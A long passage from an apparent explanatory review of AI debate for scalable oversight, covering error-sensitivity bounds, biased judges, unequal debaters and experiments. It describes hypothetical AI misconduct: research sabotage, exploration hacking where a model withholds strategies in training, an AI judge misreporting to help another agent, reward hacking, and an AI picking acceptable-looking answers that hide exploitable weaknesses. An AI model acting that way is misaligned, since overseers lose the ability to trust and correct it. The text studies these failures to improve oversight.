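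A single critic also handles obfuscated arguments no better than a debater does. It can't show the judge a false step that it can't find. If it estimates the chance of an error instead, it has the same trouble with long, fragile arguments as prover-estimator debate.

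## October 2026: how sensitive an argument may be before debate stops paying

Prover-estimator debate and the spot checks in *How to Avoid Debate* both need arguments that can survive some errors. The two theories measure this robustness differently, and neither settles whether a better protocol could work without it. Li and colleagues largely answered this question in October 2026. They measure how easily a few errors can overturn an argument with a single number, ρ, and describe a debate protocol in which the amount of work depends on ρ. They also prove that if human judgment is a black box, no other protocol can check the same argument with much less work.

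### A game of hiding errors

Suppose Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true, and an agreed rule, such as a majority vote, combines her answers into a conclusion. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims that would reverse the conclusion if Alice were wrong about exactly those. In the example of the 99 papers, if she says that 66 support a modelling assumption, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block.

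In a game between a hider and a seeker, the hider chooses a sensitive block and the seeker, without seeing it, names one subclaim. The seeker wins if that subclaim is in the block. If both play optimally, the seeker wins with probability 1/ρ, where ρ is the argument's fractional block sensitivity. Errors are easy to hide when ρ is large.

Li and colleagues define ρ by a linear program, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a sum while keeping other sums within limits. The hider gives every sensitive block *B* a weight *w*<sub>*B*</sub> of zero or more. For any one subclaim, the weights of the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1. The largest possible total is ρ:

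maximise Σ<sub>*B*</sub> *w*<sub>*B*</sub>, where Σ<sub>*B* containing *i*</sub> *w*<sub>*B*</sub> ≤ 1 for every subclaim *i*.

The seeker has a matching program, which mathematicians call the dual. The seeker gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t*<sub>*i*</sub> of zero or more, so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and makes the overall total as small as possible:

minimise Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub>, where Σ<sub>*i* in *B*</sub> *t*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ 1 for every sensitive block *B*.

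A standard theorem guarantees that both programs have the same value. Dividing the weights by ρ turns them into probabilities for the game. The hider's block then contains any given subclaim with probability at most 1/ρ, and the seeker's choice lands in any given block with probability at least 1/ρ.

This is the stability factor from prover-estimator debate with the roles reversed. In that protocol, a dishonest Bob hides small false doubts throughout an honest argument. In the new protocol, a dishonest Alice hides false subclaims and an honest Bob looks for them.

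The measure predates its use in debate. *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Kulkarni and Tal, 2013) explains that two groups had introduced it independently, as a refinement of a measure that counts how many sensitive blocks fit without overlapping. Three blocks of 17 fit into 66 papers, with 15 papers left over. Allowing fractions raises the value from 3 to 66/17, about 3.9. Kulkarni and Tal also note that, up to a constant factor, ρ is the number of answers a randomised checker has to look up. The checker must always accept if the claimed answers are right, and must reject at least half the time if the true answers lead to the opposite conclusion. Certainty requires many more checks, since proving that a majority of the 99 papers support the assumption takes 50.

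### Majorities and conjunctions

The seeker gives 66 of the 99 papers a weight of 1/17 each and the other 33 a weight of zero. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66, so its total weight is at least 1. The weights add up to 66/17, and the hider can do no better than pick 17 of the 66 at random. The 33 papers have no weight because Alice has already said that they don't support the assumption, and if she is wrong about that, her conclusion only becomes safer.

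If Alice says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, each of those 50 is a sensitive block by itself. Each therefore needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

ρ has its largest possible value, *n*, for a conjunction of *n* steps that Alice says are all true, because any single step is a sensitive block. If Alice instead claims that the conjunction fails and names the one false step, she can be wrong about the conclusion only if she is wrong about that step. ρ is then 1, and Bob knows exactly what to dispute. It can therefore take a lot of work to verify that a long program has no bugs, but very little to verify that it has one, provided Alice knows where the bug is.

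Some arguments mix the two types. Suppose a claim holds only if a dataset is genuine and a majority of the 99 papers support it, and Alice again counts 66 papers in favour. An error about the dataset overturns the claim by itself, so that subclaim needs a weight of 1. Each of the 66 papers has a weight of 1/17, so the total is 1 + 66/17, or about 4.9. Bob should dispute the dataset about 20% of the time and each of the 66 papers about 1.2% of the time.

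This example also shows how ρ differs from the robustness condition in *How to Avoid Debate*. That condition counts errors regardless of where they are, so an argument with 100 subclaims that one error can overturn is barely robust. A judge who sampled uniformly at random would need to check 50 of the 100 answers to have a 50% chance of checking the one about the dataset. With the weights above, Bob has almost the same chance after three picks.

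Li and colleagues describe robustness as a special case of their condition, in which the weights are equal. If an argument tolerates errors in a fraction ε of its answers, ρ is at most 1/ε, but an argument can have a low ρ without being robust. Still, neither framework includes the other, because robustness applies to a whole computation that is fixed in advance, while their condition applies to each split separately.

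### The protocol

The debate has a fixed number of splits, *d*, and the developers set a limit on ρ before it starts. It then runs as follows.

1. Alice answers the original question.
2. She splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. If her answers don't lead to the conclusion she gave, she loses.
3. Bob works out ρ for this split. If it is above the limit, Alice loses.
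4. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities in proportion to the dual weights. Alice now has to defend her answer to it, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. After *d* splits, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer.

If Alice says that 66 papers support the modelling assumption, Bob picks one of them, and she has to argue that this paper is correct and supports the assumption. If she says that 50 papers do and the sensitivity limit is 4, Bob points out that her argument is too sensitive and wins at once, even if she counted correctly. So even when the assumption is true, an honest Alice has to find a better argument for it.

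The protocol also requires every split to be valid, meaning that the right answers to the subclaims give the right answer to the claim. Li and colleagues make the strong assumption that people can easily verify this, and their combining rule may reject any split that is hard to check. A majority vote over published papers, for example, has a low ρ, but if journals mostly publish positive results, the majority may be wrong even when Alice describes every paper correctly. Bob's sampling doesn't help, because none of her subclaims is false.

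### Why Bob catches a false claim

If Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, she must also have answered at least one subclaim wrongly, because correct answers to all the subclaims would have led her to the correct conclusion. The subclaims she answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting exactly those answers would reverse her conclusion.

The dual weights give every sensitive block a total of at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob's random pick therefore lands on a wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend a false answer again, and the same reasoning applies to her next split. After *d* splits, the chance that she is still defending a false answer when the debate reaches the judge is at least

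1/ρ × 1/ρ × ... × 1/ρ = ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>.

If she breaks a rule, she only loses sooner. An honest Alice who knows the answer to every subclaim and stays within the limit never loses, because any answer Bob picks is correct.

Bob now only has to understand how the conclusion depends on Alice's subclaims. He doesn't have to work out which subclaim is false, as he did in the 2018 game, or even know whether one is. If he can't tell a good paper from a bad one, he can still pick one of the 66 at random.

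### What a debate costs

If Alice splits every claim into 99 subclaims, a three-level tree has 99³ = 970,299 statements at the bottom. With ρ = 4, Bob catches a false claim at least once in 4³ = 64 debates on average. The table gives the figures for other arguments of the same size, assuming every split has the same form.

| What Alice claims at each split | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Debates for Bob to catch her once, on average (at most) |
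|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 subclaims are true, and a majority must be | 50 | 1.98 | 8 |
| 66 are true, and a majority must be | 17 | 3.88 | 59 |
| 55 are true, and a majority must be | 6 | 9.17 | 770 |
| 51 are true, and a majority must be | 2 | 25.5 | 16,581 |
| 50 are true, and a majority must be | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 are true, and all must be | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

Increasing the margin from 50 to 55 papers at each split cuts the number of debates Bob needs by a factor of about 160. For a conjunction there is no reduction, because Bob needs as many debates as there are statements at the bottom.

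Conjunctions increase the number of debates less if they appear at only one level. Suppose each of the 99 papers counts only if it passes all ten of its checks. By the same proof, Bob needs 3.88 × 10, or about 39, debates for a tree with 990 checks at the bottom.

The number of debates Bob needs grows quickly with depth, even when every split is fairly tolerant. With ρ = 4, he needs up to 1,024 debates for five levels and about a million for ten. A million is far fewer than the roughly 10<sup>20</sup> statements at the bottom of a ten-level tree with 99 subclaims per split, but a one-in-a-million chance of catching a lie is still too small to train on. Li and colleagues usually assume that the depth grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, which keeps ρ<sup>*d*</sup> polynomial.

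Developers can repeat the debate to get a more reliable verdict. If Bob has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim in each debate, he needs 191 debates to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. In theory, one loss then proves that Alice was wrong, since an honest Alice never loses. In practice, a judge will sometimes misread a true statement, and Alice will sometimes be honestly mistaken about a subclaim. The theorem covers neither kind of mistake, and if they make an honest Alice lose only 1% of debates, she has about an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 191. Developers would then have to compare how often Alice loses with how often an honest debater would, which takes many more debates.

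Bob can also have a lot of work to do. His linear program has one constraint for each sensitive block, and 99 subclaims have about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> subsets. He doesn't need to list them for a majority vote or a conjunction, because the weights follow from the symmetry of the rule. He may have to list them for a complicated rule, unless he can find a shortcut or accept rough weights.

### Why no protocol can do much better

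In July, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate needs stable arguments. The lower bound in the October paper shows that it does, at least when human judgment is a black box and the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different.

The bound applies to a checker that represents an honest Bob and the judge working together. The checker sees the entire argument tree, not just one path through it, and can question Alice as much as it likes. It may look up *m* answers at the bottom, choosing each one after seeing the previous ones. If ρ is at least some value at every split, there is always a way to change the true answers that reverses the conclusion and that the checker notices with probability at most *m*/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

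The proof is easiest to follow for a conjunction of 100 steps. Suppose the steps are all true and the checker looks up ten of them. Its chances of looking up each step add up to at most ten, so at least one step has no more than a 10% chance of being looked up. If we make that step false, the conclusion becomes false, but at least 90% of the time the checker sees what it saw before and gives the same verdict.

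For other rules, the proof uses the hider's weights. If we choose a sensitive block at random with those weights, each answer has at most a 1/ρ chance of being in it. On average, the block therefore contains at most *m*/ρ of the *m* answers that the checker looks up, so for at least one block, the checker has at most an *m*/ρ chance of looking up any of its answers. Changing the answers in that block reverses the conclusion, and the checker can notice only by looking up one of them.

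In a tree, the hider first chooses a block of subclaims near the top that the checker is unlikely to examine, then a similar block within each of those subclaims, and so on down. Each level makes the errors ρ times harder to find. In *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013) had already found that when one rule is nested inside another, the combined rule's value on this measure is at most the product of the separate values, and equals it under fairly general conditions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this older theory gives the same bound when the bottom answers are independent. Their version adds a debate setting in which the checker can see the tree and talk to Alice.

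To be right at least 90% of the time whatever the answers are, a checker has to look up at least 0.8 × ρ<sup>*d*</sup> of them. That is 52 answers when ρ<sup>*d*</sup> is 64, and about 776,000 for the three-level conjunction. The protocol needs a number of debates proportional to ρ<sup>*d*</sup> and looks up one answer in each, so its number of lookups is within a constant factor of the minimum for this level of reliability. Li and colleagues call the protocol instance optimal because this holds for each individual argument tree.

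A lookup by Bob counts as much as one by the judge, even though Bob only has to predict what a person would answer. The bound is therefore compatible with doubly-efficient debate, where Bob makes a prediction for every step and a person answers one question. It limits how much work the debaters can avoid but does not determine how much of that work people have to do.

### Guarantees that don't depend on the opponent

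The new protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate and needs a similar number of debates, since both depend on ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. Its main improvement over the older protocol is stronger guarantees.

Under the Stackelberg equilibrium of prover-estimator debate, Bob's best reply depends on Alice's strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he keeps up with her. In the new protocol, an honest Alice with a suitable argument wins against any Bob, and a Bob who follows the sampling procedure has his guaranteed chance against any Alice. Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters. (A Bob who happens to know which subclaim is false can do better by choosing it directly, which does an honest Alice no harm.)

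Bob's strategy is also much simpler. In prover-estimator debate, its size grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split, but here he can handle 99 papers by picking one of 66 at random.

The older guarantee also held only on average across a pool of questions, so Bob might lose every debate about one type of safety test. In the new protocol, every false answer has at least a ρ<sup>−*d*</sup> chance of losing, including answers to unusual questions. Developers could therefore repeat the debate on a single important claim after training, repeating it more times if the argument is more sensitive. In July, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary, but the October paper, by four of the same researchers, shows that it isn't necessary for these problems.

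However, Bob's part is now so simple that it is unclear why he has to be an AI. If the combining rule is precise, an ordinary program can calculate the weights and pick a subclaim. The judge then asks a single AI random questions, as in the interactive proofs of *How to Avoid Debate*, and there is no real opponent. A capable Bob would still be useful if the rule is in ordinary language and he has to work out how sensitive it is, or if he has a good idea where the error might be. The theorem doesn't account for such knowledge, so it is weak evidence that a second AI improves on random checks by the judge.

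### A price for small and robust arguments

Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020 that when debaters can't find flaws, we can trust only arguments that are either small or robust enough for a random search for flaws to work. The new theorems support this view and quantify it. Debate is practical for an argument if ρ<sup>*d*</sup> is small, either because the tree has few statements or because each split tolerates many errors. In the three-level tree with 66 supporting papers at each split, a false conclusion requires at least 17³ = 4,913 false statements among the 287,496 that Alice relies on, or about one in 59.

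The earlier version of this test assumed that Bob guesses evenly at every split. He can now concentrate on the subclaims that matter most, and can win immediately if Alice's argument is too fragile. The lower bound implies that no cleverer way of choosing would help much in the worst case, which makes it less likely that better rules alone can make debate work for long conjunctive arguments.

The factoring example shows why debate needs a limit on depth as well as on ρ. Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number and none above it. This is a conjunction of only two parts, so ρ is 2, but she needs about a thousand such splits, which leaves Bob a guaranteed chance of only 1 in 2<sup>1000</sup> of catching her. If the rules allow only ten splits, her last subclaim still covers far too many numbers for a person to judge in one step, so she loses.

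An honest Alice might have a proof, 1,000 elementary steps long, that RSA-2048 is composite. She can reach any step in ten splits, so she wins if the developers accept a conjunction of that size. Bob would need about 1,000 debates to be likely to find a single error, so debate saves no work over checking every step. The protocol distinguishes the two arguments by size, and it would reject a true claim whose only proof was as long as the search for factors.

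### What might get round the bound

One of the two main ways Li and colleagues see to go further is to use the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, perhaps by exploiting the limits on her computing power. The trapdoor questions of 2024 were an attempt of this kind. The lower bound is for an Alice who can use any strategy, so it doesn't rule out protocols that work only against one with limited computing power.

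The other option is to stop treating human judgment as a black box. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the methods of classical interactive proofs would carry over to people, because someone would have to "read the code" of human judgment. They think a weaker assumption might be enough. The low-degree oracles in *How to Avoid Debate* are one example, although human answers are unlikely to fit that assumption.

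Overlap between questions can also reduce the work needed. If all 99 parts of a conjunction depend on the same question, one answer settles them all, which is why the proof requires the bottom questions to be different. The questions in real arguments often overlap somewhat. For instance, fifty functions in a program may be correct only if the same library behaves as documented, so one lookup would settle part of the case for each of them.

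The bound is also for a given tree. Alice may know a shorter or less sensitive argument for the same claim, such as the perpetual motion argument in the water-pipe debate, which avoided the details of pressure. For mathematical steps, she may be able to use a computer-checked proof.

The most promising way around the bound in practice may be to use the fact that human judgments are partly predictable. The proof shows that every checker would miss some pattern of answers, but a real group of people might never produce that pattern. If papers from the same laboratory tend to have the same flaws, then once Bob finds one bad paper, he knows where to look for others. He would then do better than the bound suggests on most questions, though Alice would have an incentive to put her errors where his predictions are worst.

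## Since 2025: biased judges, unequal debaters and questions with many acceptable answers

The October 2026 lower bound sets the minimum number of human answers a checker must look up, and it assumes every answer is true. Real judges make mistakes, and often make the same mistakes as each other. Debate can therefore fail even if the argument is short, tolerates errors and has no hidden flaw. It can also fail if one debater knows more than the other, or if a question has many acceptable answers and the AI has its own reasons for choosing one of them.

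*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, shows where each of these problems fits into a safety argument. The argument concerns a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Its developers have trained it by debate and want to show that it won't sabotage the research. They send it a question and let it work in an isolated datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, on something that would take a person one or two weeks. The agent returns a paper, and the developers reset the datacentre.

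### The computation that debate replaces

Since the developers can't check the agent's answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process called M. M considers every way to split a claim into subclaims, keeps splitting each subclaim down to the last level, and asks a human judge (or a model imitating one) about every statement there. If each claim can be split in five ways, each with ten subclaims, M follows 50 branches at each split. After four splits it needs 6.25 million judgments, while a debate follows one path and needs one judgment.

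The developers have to show that trained debaters give the same answers as M, apart from small errors, and that M is right about most questions even with those errors. An obfuscated argument would violate the first requirement, because M would check the false statement that neither debater can find. So would a debater who misses an objection that M would include. Biased judges cause a different problem, because M relies on the same judges and a debate that matched M perfectly would reproduce their mistakes.

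M can be wrong even if the judges make no mistakes. Alice might use "safe" to mean "passed our tests" in one subclaim and "can't cause harm" in another. Each statement could be true in its own sense, and a judge who sees only one of them wouldn't notice the switch. Cross-examination can expose this, but Buhl and colleagues say that prover-estimator debate doesn't. They hope that a later protocol will combine the two.

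### When judges share a bias

Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out over many training debates, but mistakes in a consistent direction don't, and a debater can learn to exploit them.

Charlie Steiner raised the problem of biased judges in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post on prover-estimator debate. Suppose people tend to believe statements that sound positive and doubt statements that sound negative. Alice, the prover, writes the subclaims, so she controls how they sound. Bob, the estimator, could try to predict what the judge will say instead of what is true, but the judge's answers may contradict each other.

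For example, "the filter stops 95% of attacks" and "the filter lets 5% of attacks through" describe the same fact. Suppose judges accept the first wording 90% of the time and the second 40% of the time. If Bob gives both statements 65%, he is wrong about the judges by 25 percentage points each time, in a direction that Alice can predict. If he gives them 90% and 40%, he contradicts himself, and Alice can use the contradiction to win. Steiner concluded that Bob had no defence.

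Irving replied by separating the question of whether the full computation would be safe if run with small errors from the question of whether debate training produces something equivalent to it. A shared bias can make the full computation unsafe, whether or not debate training matches it. This distinction identifies where the problem arises but doesn't solve it, and Irving called the problem a big issue. He was particularly concerned about AI systems that do safety research, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

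Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) develop this concern in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success and human judgment of it is systematically flawed, and they argue that alignment research includes many such tasks. Training makes this worse by removing the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaving the ones they miss. The agents may also share weights and training data, so ten favourable reports could all contain the same error. Bowkis and colleagues, who include the debate researchers Irving and Pfau, warn that debate may not work on these tasks because it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence with correlated errors.

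### Letting Bob overrule the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a partial remedy. He assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, although nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob chooses a filter that selects at most that fraction of questions. Whenever the debate reaches one of these questions, Bob may replace the judge's answer with his own.

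If people's mistakes are that rare, Bob can choose a filter that covers exactly those mistakes and correct them, so a false claim that depends on the judges' bias loses. He can also use the filter dishonestly against a true claim, so an honest Alice needs an argument that holds up against any set of wrong answers of that size. With unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when such an argument exists.

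It is hard to choose the pool of questions that defines the fraction. Suppose ε is 1% and the pool is everything people normally ask. Questions about one rare disease might make up 0.01% of the pool, so Bob could replace every answer about that disease and use only a hundredth of his allowance. An honest Alice could then never win a debate about the disease. Wei Dai, a reader of the post, made a similar objection using questions about whether a particular computer program ever stops running.

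Developers could instead measure ε on the questions that debates reach, which they can observe. But the debaters influence which questions those are. If they learn to steer half of all debates towards statements that people misjudge, the judges will be wrong half the time, however reliable they are on ordinary questions.

Bob's filter is also far too large to write down. Irving suggests using a copy of Bob from before the debate, as in cross-examination, and asking this copy, called Cliff, about each question as it comes up. The judge also tests Cliff on sample questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. However, Cliff would need to have anticipated a huge range of questions, and Irving didn't know how to avoid this.

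Dai also asked how anyone could choose ε for questions with no known answers. Irving suggested that developers could have teams of experts spend much longer on some of the questions, then compare their answers with the ordinary judges'. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the AI stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. Irving said the second option "isn't amazing", and it sets the safety margin by how large ε can be while the AI remains useful rather than by how often people are wrong.

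### Whether simpler protocols help with bias

Direct judging and consultancy depend on the same judges, so neither removes a shared bias. In debate, an opponent can at least point out that two statements mean the same thing. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many judges already had strong beliefs. With debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds were right 78.5% of the time.

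That result is encouraging for accuracy, but Buhl and colleagues need AI judges that imitate people without adding systematic errors of their own. A judge that is right more often than the people it represents may be useful, but it doesn't imitate them closely. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives more reason for caution, since its main finding is that human and AI judges respond differently to debate. Buhl and colleagues also worry that a capable AI judge could deliberately misreport what people would say, perhaps to help the agent it is judging.

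Simpler protocols that succeeded earlier may not keep working either. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed work that seemed to show such protocols helping people check AI answers. It found that people probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

For a task such as deciding whether a new safety method works, the best alternative to debate is a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If the method is a filter, and developers can attack it a thousand times and count how many attacks get through, they should do that before holding a debate. Debate is more useful for questions the count doesn't settle, such as whether the attacks were realistic, but optimism can also mislead the judge on those questions.

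### When one debater knows more

A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that their theory assumes both debaters can use the same heuristics (learned rules of thumb).

In the earlier example with one false subclaim among 100, Bob could safely call each one 99% likely to be true only because Alice didn't know which was false. If she knows, she picks that subclaim, says that Bob's figure is too high, and gains 0.99 times the stakes, so the protocol rewards her for a false answer. Bob could prevent this by lowering his figure for that subclaim, but only if he also knew it was false.

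Irving agreed that the theory fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model, because she could then make arguments that Bob can't handle. He thought Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar Bob who could read her reasoning or see everything she had seen. Developers would therefore have to give Bob this access as well as the same abilities as Alice.

If a company uses its newest model to write security software and an older, more trusted model to review it, the new model could leave a weakness that the old one doesn't recognise. Prover-estimator debate is a poor choice here, and a simpler protocol may do better. If the judge uses Li and colleagues' random checks without a second AI, the new model's extra knowledge doesn't reduce the guaranteed chance of catching it. But the argument still has to tolerate errors, and a person has to be able to recognise the weakness once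 the check reaches it.

Equal knowledge doesn't guarantee that Bob will use what he knows. Buhl and colleagues consider exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some successful strategies in training so that training won't reinforce them. For example, Bob might never raise a counterargument that he doesn't want people to learn about. If Alice is a copy with the same aims, she has no reason to expose him. One test they suggest is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is evidence that she wasn't holding back better strategies. They say nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, which they regard as a major gap in their argument.

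### When the debaters know the same things

When two debaters have the same knowledge, the second may have little to add. *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) derives a formula for how much debate adds, based on how much the two models' knowledge differs. Young represents each model's knowledge as a flat surface in a high-dimensional space and measures the difference by the angles between the two surfaces. If both models learned from the same data, debate is no better than reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model learns from another model's ratings without a debate.

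This need not conflict with Irving's requirement that Bob know what Alice knows, because the two results concern different questions. Young asks how much a second model's knowledge can improve the answer, while Irving asks whether the second model can stop the first from getting away with a lie. A copy of the first model may be able to do that even if it knows nothing new, because it has a strong incentive to look for flaws in the first model's solution, while the first model has little.

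*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) supports this explanation. Its two debaters were the same model with different instructions, and neither could read the other's private reasoning. One solved a mathematics problem, and the other criticised the solution for an AI judge. Debate reduced reward hacking, where a model learns to please the judge instead of solving the problem, compared with training a single AI on the judge's verdicts. Young's formula is therefore a poor reason to dismiss debate between copies of a model, at least when the aim is to discourage reward hacking.

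Young also considers cases where only one AI has the relevant knowledge and cases where each has part of it. Suppose one AI knows how a drug affects the liver and another knows that a patient has a rare liver condition. Together they could work out that the drug is dangerous, but if each is rewarded only for winning, they might not share these facts. Young finds that strong incentives to compete can prevent this kind of coordination.

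A cooperative protocol may be better for such tasks. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models identified where they disagreed, examined the evidence together, and either agreed or isolated the point that divided them. Less expert models then judged correctly 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. But cooperation gives a dishonest model more opportunity to mislead, so this protocol is safer when the main risk is missing knowledge than when it is deception.

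The judge's knowledge matters too. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends testing whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If it isn't, its criticism may only confuse the judge, and direct judging uses fewer resources.

### When many answers would do

Even with reliable judges and equally capable debaters, a correct answer can be harmful. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) gives the example of an AI that advises researchers on which experiments to run next. All its suggestions are sensible, but it consistently avoids mentioning anything the researchers have overlooked. Pfau and Irving call this exploitable search, because the AI uses its freedom to choose among acceptable answers for a purpose of its own.

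One reader objected that this example is a case of deliberate underperformance. The reader argued that judges comparing two sets of advice would prefer the one that mentioned the oversight, so training could reward that advice. The reader thought a better example was an answer that does well on everything people can check but contains a very subtle weakness. One of the post's authors replied that a problem might be hard to explain to a judge, or might arise only from many steps that no reviewer sees together.

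In the safety case, this problem affects the last part of the argument, where developers claim that an occasional error can't do serious harm. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, debate keeps its error rate to 1%, and effective sabotage takes 50 bad actions. The agent makes only about ten errors, too few for sabotage. But if it can achieve the same result by choosing among acceptable options, none of its choices counts as an error, so a low error rate doesn't prevent the sabotage. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that debating each answer may miss errors that are harmless individually but harmful together, and they name unexploitable search as a possible solution.

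Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a similar freedom exists within the debate itself. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is with accurate evidence, but choose evidence that also suggests somebody neglected its maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but may also come to believe there was neglect, which nobody debated. They prove that doubly-efficient debate allows this because it tolerates small inaccuracies in Alice's figures. They reduce the problem by letting Bob also challenge a bias that persists over many rounds, which gives the judge more work. Their guarantee covers only the strategy they studied.

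### A game that makes the choice unpredictable

Pfau and Irving propose a separate game to stop an AI from using this freedom.

1. Bob secretly chooses a category of answers to call "evil".
2. Alice gives an answer without knowing the category.
3. If her answer is outside the category, she wins.
4. If it is inside, Bob wins if he can give an equally good answer that is outside it.

For example, suppose ten software libraries would suit a project equally well, and Alice always chooses the one with a weakness that she could exploit later. Bob can learn to predict her choice and offer another library, even if he doesn't know about the weakness. Alice then does best by choosing at random, so Bob guesses right only one time in ten. She uses the weak library in about a tenth of projects instead of all of them.

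Pfau and Irving assume that every bad answer has a good one close to it with a similar score. If so, at least half of Alice's answers are good at the ideal solution of the game. This gives little protection if one bad answer could cause a disaster. It gives more protection against a plan that needs 20 bad answers in a row, which would succeed at most about once in a million attempts if Alice chose each answer independently.

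Pfau and Irving would have Bob define his categories with short written descriptions, which can capture meaningful differences and mostly ignore trivial ones. If developers simply rewarded the AI for varied answers, it might change only the names in a program and keep the weakness.

One critic pointed out that Bob could also put good answers in the "evil" category, which would push an honest Alice towards bad ones. One of the post's authors replied that most categories would describe harmless differences, so Alice could vary those. The author accepted that preventing every dangerous answer would require a very strong assumption, and doubted that this assumption holds for hidden weaknesses in code.

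The critic preferred a simpler method. People would continue some of the AI's half-finished work, a second model would learn to imitate them, and developers would penalise the AI for actions the imitator would be unlikely to take. This discourages strange choices directly, without an opponent. The author objected that the method needs a steady supply of human work and may limit the AI to human ability.

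Direct judging and consultancy don't solve the problem either, because they also check only whether an answer is acceptable. In the software project, developers could avoid most of the problem with a short list of approved libraries. Research advice has no such list, so developers would have to choose between the game and the penalty. Pfau and Irving suggested testing the game by teaching a model to write code with security weaknesses, then checking whether training on the game brings the rate of weaknesses back to normal.

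## 2022 to 2026: what experiments show about which tasks favour debate

Most experiments on debate have been simpler than the one Pfau and Irving suggested. Researchers take questions with known answers, have two debaters argue before a judge who knows less, and count how often the judge picks the right answer. This tests fairly well whether an opponent helps, but it reveals much less about the theory's other predictions. Researchers have varied the questions, the judges and the rules, but not how many errors an argument can contain before its conclusion fails, or how hard those errors are to find.

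### Questions about a hidden text

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. In the usual set-up, the debaters can read the passage and the judge can't.

Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people debate in writing before human judges. *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* tested one argument from each side, and a follow-up tested two turns. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

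Michael and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), again with QuALITY. Their human debaters were more skilled, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate stopped helping. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many of the judges' errors in the human consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can quote that evidence.

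*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters and a program that checked that each quotation appeared in the passage. Debate helped weaker judges, and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. But Kenton and colleagues, who reused the questions, point to two results that make this less impressive. Judges did no better after several rounds than after one, so they may have had all they needed before either debater answered the other. Judges who saw only the checked quotations also did better than judges who read the surrounding arguments as well.

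These questions test obfuscation poorly. A few quotations are usually enough to argue for an answer, and an opponent who has read the passage can look for a quotation that contradicts it. In 2023, the consultants hid facts that any second reader could have found.

### Nine sets of questions and four judges

Kenton and colleagues wanted the debaters' advantage to come from ability as well as from a text hidden from the judge. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets. Three sets came with an article that the judge couldn't see. Five had text questions with nothing hidden, covering school mathematics, logic, academic subjects, common misconceptions and very hard science. The last set included images. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 150 words each, and four models were tested as judges.

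Debate's gain over direct judging depended on the judge as well as the task. In the table, *p* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two protocols were equally good.

| Judge | Debate compared with direct judging, article hidden | Debate compared with direct judging, text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
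| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as judges are the most informative. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit much from a debate, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the image questions, and debate made no clear difference on them (*p* = 0.11).

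The theory roughly predicts a small gain for questions like these, where the whole argument for an answer fits on a page. The result is therefore weak evidence against debate on long arguments and doesn't support using it there.

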